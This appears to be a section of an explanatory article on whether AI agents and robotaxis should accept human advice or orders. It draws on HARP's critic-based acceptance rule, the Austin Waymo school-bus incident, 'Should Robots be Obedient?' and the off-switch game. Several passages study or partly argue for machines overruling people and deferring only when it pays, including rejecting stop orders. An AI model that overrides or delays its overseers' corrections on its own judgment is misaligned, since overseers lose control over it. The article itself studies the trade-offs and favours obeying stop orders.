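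| Rule | What it needs | When the robot searches the right wing | Can advice change its view of the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only actions valued above its own choice | Accurate values | Never | No |
| Tolerance | Accurate values and a tolerance suited to the helper | If the tolerance is at least 0.5 | Only if it trained with suggestions as an input |
| Penalty for overruling | Accurate values and a penalty on the scale of the rewards | If the penalty is above 1 | Only if it trained with suggestions as an input |
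| Overrule only if better for every goal | Accurate values for each possible goal | If it is at least as good for some goal | No |
| Suggestion as evidence | A model of the hidden situation and of how helpers choose | If the suggestion makes that wing more valuable | Yes |
| Adviser's score | Many practice games with the adviser | With a fixed probability | No |
| Record of results | Many completed tasks with each helper | If the helper's record is good enough | No, only its trust in the helper |
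| Dialogue | A language model and a helper who can explain | If the answers lead to that plan | Yes |

If advice can't change an agent's view of the situation, the tolerance rule works best when the agent is nearly right. Suppose the robot had wrongly valued the right wing at 1 instead of 4. After the subtraction, the values of the left wing, the right wing and waiting would be 4, 0 and 2, and the robot would follow the helper only at a tolerance of 1, which accepts every suggestion. Treating the suggestion as evidence could still change the robot's belief, provided it had given the right wing some chance of being correct.

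That makes evidence the better basis for judging non-experts, but the evidence rule is also the hardest to apply to a team like HARP's. The agent needs a list of possible hidden situations and the value of every action in each. Asmar and Kochenderfer could calculate these for small grid games, but a StarCraft battle has far too many possible states to do the same. The tolerance rule would be much easier to add, because HARP's critic already scores groupings. The team could accept a grouping that scored slightly below its current one, though someone would still have to decide how much lower the score could be.

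## When bad advice passes the check and good advice fails it

A HARP team asks for help when its value estimates look unusual. It then uses a critic that learned from the same estimates to decide whether to accept the help. The check is therefore likely to be least accurate when the team most depends on it. Any rule that compares a suggestion with the agents' own values has the same problem.

The team can accept a suggestion that makes the result worse, or reject one that would have improved it. Suppose the current grouping of five marines would yield a return of 10, and a person proposes one that would yield only 8. If the critic estimates 9 for the current grouping and 9.5 for the proposal, the team switches to the worse grouping, even though neither estimate is far off. If the proposal would instead yield 12, but the critic estimates 11 for it and 11.5 for the current grouping, the team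 rejects the better grouping.

If the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the two mistakes are equally common in this example:

| Typical error in each score (standard deviation) | Harmful proposal accepted | Useful proposal rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 36% | 36% |

The quality of the helper matters too. If only three in ten of a non-expert's proposals are useful, 17% of the proposals the team accepts are harmful when the typical error is 1, and 57% are harmful when it is 4.

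The team could require a proposal to beat the current grouping by at least 2 points. With a typical error of 4, this would cut the share of harmful proposals accepted from 36% to 24%, but the team would also reject half of the useful ones. A margin makes more sense for a team that is doing reasonably well than for one about to be wiped out, which has little to lose by trying a bad idea.

### Why unfamiliar options can look too good

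Learned values also tend to be too high for options the agents rarely met in training, which is a worse problem than random noise. Researchers call the underlying fault extrapolation error and have studied it most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. According to *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), the estimate for an option can be arbitrarily bad if the data contain too few similar examples. *For SALE* (2023) calls the value of an action missing from the data "effectively a guess".

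Guesses can be too low or too high, but training favours the high ones because many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by taking the highest estimate among the actions available next. Suppose there are ten actions, each truly worth 5, and the estimates have a typical error of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1. The algorithm then uses this inflated value to estimate the value of earlier situations.

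An agent that is still learning can correct the mistake by taking the overrated action and receiving 5. A deployed team doesn't learn, so it will overrate the action again.

HARP's critic copies the main network's group values, including any overestimates. It could also overestimate or underestimate the value of unfamiliar groupings, and the acceptance rule lets through those it overestimates.

The problem can get worse as a team grows. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that errors spread from unseen inputs to familiar ones at a rate that depends on the number of possible actions relative to the amount of data. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten marines with 11 actions each have almost 26 billion joint actions, so a record of ten million steps could include at most 0.04% of them, even ignoring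 the different situations in which each might occur. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2021) also reports that extrapolation error can be more severe with several agents than with one.

The usual remedies keep the agents close to behaviour in the data or lower the values of unfamiliar actions, as *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Lowering values is difficult to do well for a team because, according to *B3C* (2025), a simple penalty on joint actions can become far too large as agents are added, which damages performance. *AlberDICE* (2023) instead trains each agent using only combinations of actions that occur in the data, so the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an unseen combination.

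An acceptance rule can't use that solution, because the critic has to score a grouping that a person has just proposed and that the team may never have used.

### Repeated proposals

In HARP, a person whose proposal fails can try again. If a bad proposal passes with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ bad proposals passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each bad proposal independently passes the check with probability $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one passes is 67% after five proposals and 89% after ten. A check that blocks four out of five bad proposals is therefore weak protection against a helper who keeps making them.

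The errors won't be fully independent. If several proposals differ only in where one marine goes, the critic may make the same mistake about all of them. In the extreme case where they all pass or all fail, the chance stays at 20% however often the person tries. Every proposal is also compared with the same score for the current grouping, so if the critic has underrated that grouping, they all pass more easily.

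Feedback could make the problem worse. A helper who sees the scores can keep the changes that raise them and drop the rest. This works well if the critic is accurate, but if it isn't, the helper is likely to find groupings that it scores too highly. HARP's designers want helpers to learn from the feedback, but the acceptance rate could rise either because helpers are learning to play better or because they are learning what the critic overrates.

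The software could limit the number of tries or make the test stricter. To keep the overall risk at 20% across five independent tries, each bad proposal must pass no more than 4.4% of the time. In the example with a typical error of 4, a proposal would then have to beat the current grouping by about 7.7 points, and a useful one would pass only 16% of the time. A limit of one or two tries would usually be better, because it doesn't make the test more likely to reject a good first suggestion.

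### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless car acted on a wrong answer from a person. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has released only a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the lane beside the Waymo passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and nobody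 crashed.

A few weeks later, companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles don't depend on good advice. Waymo wrote that its car can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override risky input, and Zoox that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Markey's office attributes such an assurance to all seven companies and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. Tesla promised less in its published letter, which describes a "safety envelope" for remote actions, with limits on speed and checks on the connection and the vehicle, but no test of whether the advice is right.

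These assurances mostly concern suggested movements, which a car can check against its own sensors. In a video that Waymo cites, a car delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, and Motional gives the similar example of an object in the planned path. In Austin, the agent answered a question of fact instead of suggesting a path, and the lane past the bus may well have been clear. A check for obstacles can't catch the agent's mistake, because the danger is that a child might step out, and the rule against passing depends on the signals that the car had asked about.

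The car could still have weighed the answer against what it had seen. Suppose it had put the chance that the bus's signals were active at 80%, and human agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After one "No", that chance is still 7.5%. If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should wait. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why an answer from a usually reliable person may not be enough when a mistake would be very harmful.

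The NTSB has established the order of events but not the probable cause. It's unclear why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, how the answer factored into the car's decision, and whether the car would eventually have moved without it. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates what the NTSB has found. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's page gives only the order of events.

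Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, so an agent in Michigan probably had one. A slow connection is also unlikely to be the explanation unless something unusual went wrong. The typical delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and several cars had time to pass the bus before the answer came.

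Waymo had already had trouble with school buses for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the company explained that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo changed the software in November 2025, two months before the incident with the wrong answer. That change could prevent a car from driving on because of its own calculation, but it wouldn't necessarily protect against bad advice.

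The incidents continued, and the NTSB added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, though Waymo says it has received no citations since March. It's unclear how many of these incidents involved advice from a person.

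The NTSB doesn't appear to have published further findings about the January incident. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months and cautioned against guessing the root cause in the meantime.

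### When a robot does better by disobeying

The Austin car might have done better to distrust the person. Whether robots should do this in general is an older argument. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that doesn't know what a person wants and has to learn it from the person's orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The researchers measured the benefit of independence as

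$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward by the person's own standards. A robot that always obeys has a $\Delta$ of zero. The researchers proved that a robot with a correct model, which makes the best use of all the orders so far, never has a negative $\Delta$. It is positive unless the person never makes mistakes.

Suppose a person wants a delivery robot to take the faster of two routes, which is worth 5 more, but names the slower one by mistake in one order out of ten. After enough orders, the robot can work out the preference and take the faster route every time. This is worth an average of 0.5 more per trip than following every order.

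Now suppose that only half of the orders for the slower route were mistakes. The person gave the other half after seeing ice on the faster route, and ice makes that route worth 20 less than the slower one. If the robot's model includes speed but not ice, the robot treats all these orders as mistakes and takes the faster route. It gains 5 on 5% of trips and loses 20 on another 5%, so on average it does 0.75 per trip worse than if it had obeyed.

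Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person. Leaving features out of the robot's model did much more harm than adding irrelevant ones. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still gained from not always obeying.

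The robot can also test whether its model is missing something. It obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If the model has the right features, they nearly always do. If they often don't, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

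HARP's agents, by contrast, are given the goal and may be wrong only about how to reach it. But the warning about missing features still applies. If the critic's inputs contain no sign of an ambush that the helper can see, good advice to retreat looks like a mistake. The test for a bad model is harder to apply to HARP because it relies on a robot that fits its model to the person's orders, whereas HARP's critic learns from the team's own play. If the critic rejects most of a person's suggestions, either the critic or the suggestions could be wrong.

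Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. A designer of a HARP-like team could object that the person giving orders in that work at least knows what they want, while a non-expert helper may know less about the task than the agents do. This is a fair objection to obeying every suggestion about tactics, but it is weaker when the helper is relying on something the agents can't observe.

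### What a machine gains by deferring

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, a robot chooses once whether to act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its planned action being worth 10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case applies, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

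If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$. At an error rate of 10% this is 5, which is much better than acting. At 50% it is 1, so the robot should act. If the robot is instead 95% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9, and waiting is worth more only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

In this example, the robot gains by deferring as long as the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Milli and colleagues describe the general result as a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

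The robot also needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. If it is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time, it will refuse to defer to a person who errs 10% of the time, and its average reward will be 2 instead of 5. Inflated values can therefore make a machine disobey in exactly the cases where it should defer. HARP's acceptance rule does not account for this, because it compares two scores without considering the uncertainty in either.

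### Advice and orders to stop

Software needs to treat an order to stop a task differently from advice on how to do it. Suppose a team of warehouse robots has an expected return of 12 if it carries on and 0 if it stands still. A person orders the robots to stop because someone has walked into the aisle. If the software accepts only proposals that score higher than the current plan, it will reject the order. A tolerance rule would also reject it if standing still were the worst option, unless the tolerance were high enough to accept every proposal.

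The value check fails here because the reward may not cover the reason for the order. The robots earn rewards for moving shelves, and their designers may not have included a penalty for frightening or injuring a visitor. The order itself is evidence that something is wrong, but a critic that receives only the robots' own states can't use it.

Another argument for always obeying a stop order is that a needless stop, which can usually be reversed within seconds, does less harm than an accident, which may be irreversible. For example, if nine orders out of ten are needless and each loses 1, while the tenth prevents a loss of 50, obeying all ten gains an average of 4.1 per order.

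Stopping isn't always safe. A car that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and the cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco blackout added to the traffic jams. A robot that stops while helping to carry a heavy load may make its partner drop it. An order may also come from the wrong person. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control.

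People who favour obedience can reply that these are reasons to verify who is giving the order and to plan how to stop, not reasons to let the machine decide whether to stop. Waymo's cars, for example, are designed to look for a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But a machine allowed to choose when to stop can also keep delaying. A sensible compromise would let the agents choose the safest way to stop within a fixed time, without comparing values.

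An order to stop should also hold until someone with authority lifts it, whereas advice about which route to take can reasonably expire when the situation changes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a May 2026 crash, drawing on a recall filing. A police officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward and hit another vehicle.

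### Possible remedies

HARP could use a second critic, trained separately on the results of battles with randomly chosen groupings. Its training would then include the kinds of grouping that people propose, and it wouldn't copy the main network's errors. If each critic independently passed 20% of bad proposals and 80% of good ones, both would pass only 4% of the bad proposals, but also only 64% of the good ones. The critics might still make some of the same mistakes, because they would receive the same information about the battle. HARP's designers report no test of a second critic.

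Coverage would be a problem for large teams because they have too many possible groupings to try each one in a wide range of situations. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (2021) argues that methods for eliminating extrapolation error assume more data than is available in many practical uses, including robotics.

Researchers have tested penalties on unfamiliar options far more, but as a way to train agents from recorded data. Jiang and colleagues used one in their robot's decision to ask for help. In an acceptance rule, the software might subtract 4 from the score of any grouping unlike those in training. A proposal that scored 13 would then drop to 9 and lose to a current grouping that scored 10. Rejecting it is right if its true value is 8 but wrong if it's 12. The penalty would reject some of the most valuable help, because a team in an unfamiliar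 situation may need a grouping it didn't see in training.

A second person could confirm answers where a mistake would be serious. In the school bus example, a second independent "No" would reduce the chance of active signals from 7.5% to less than 0.2%, low enough for the car to proceed. But two people who look at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, so the second should ideally see a later image or one from a different camera. Using two people for every request would also halve the number of requests a pool of helpers could answer. The robotaxi companies describe supervisors, audits and ways to escalate difficult cases, but not a routine second opinion before a vehicle acts. A trial could be fairly simple, because the companies already have recordings of real requests to show to pairs of helpers.

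Some vehicles on public roads already use a safe default while they wait for an answer. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks don't need an answer to stay safe and would, for example, pull off the freeway if none came. The blackout showed the weakness of such defaults when many vehicles wait at once. The Austin car's default of staying where it was was a good one, but one wrong answer overrode it. A default protects agents from a late answer, but it protects them from a bad one only if the software also returns to the default when an answer contradicts strong evidence from the sensors.

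Engineers could estimate how often each kind of error occurs by logging both the advice that agents accepted and the advice they rejected. After a task, the engineers could replay each situation in a simulator, once with the suggestion and once without it. They would need both sets because an accident log shows only harmful advice that passed the check, and the only sign that useful advice was rejected is a result that could have been better.

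The robotaxi companies already keep much of the raw material. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, and May Mobility turns badly handled cases into simulations for training its staff. Motional trains its cars on paths that its staff have reviewed. Motional also reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these are shares of the total, so we can't tell from them how many requests remain. In their letters, none of the companies reports how often a vehicle rejected advice or how often it was right to do so.
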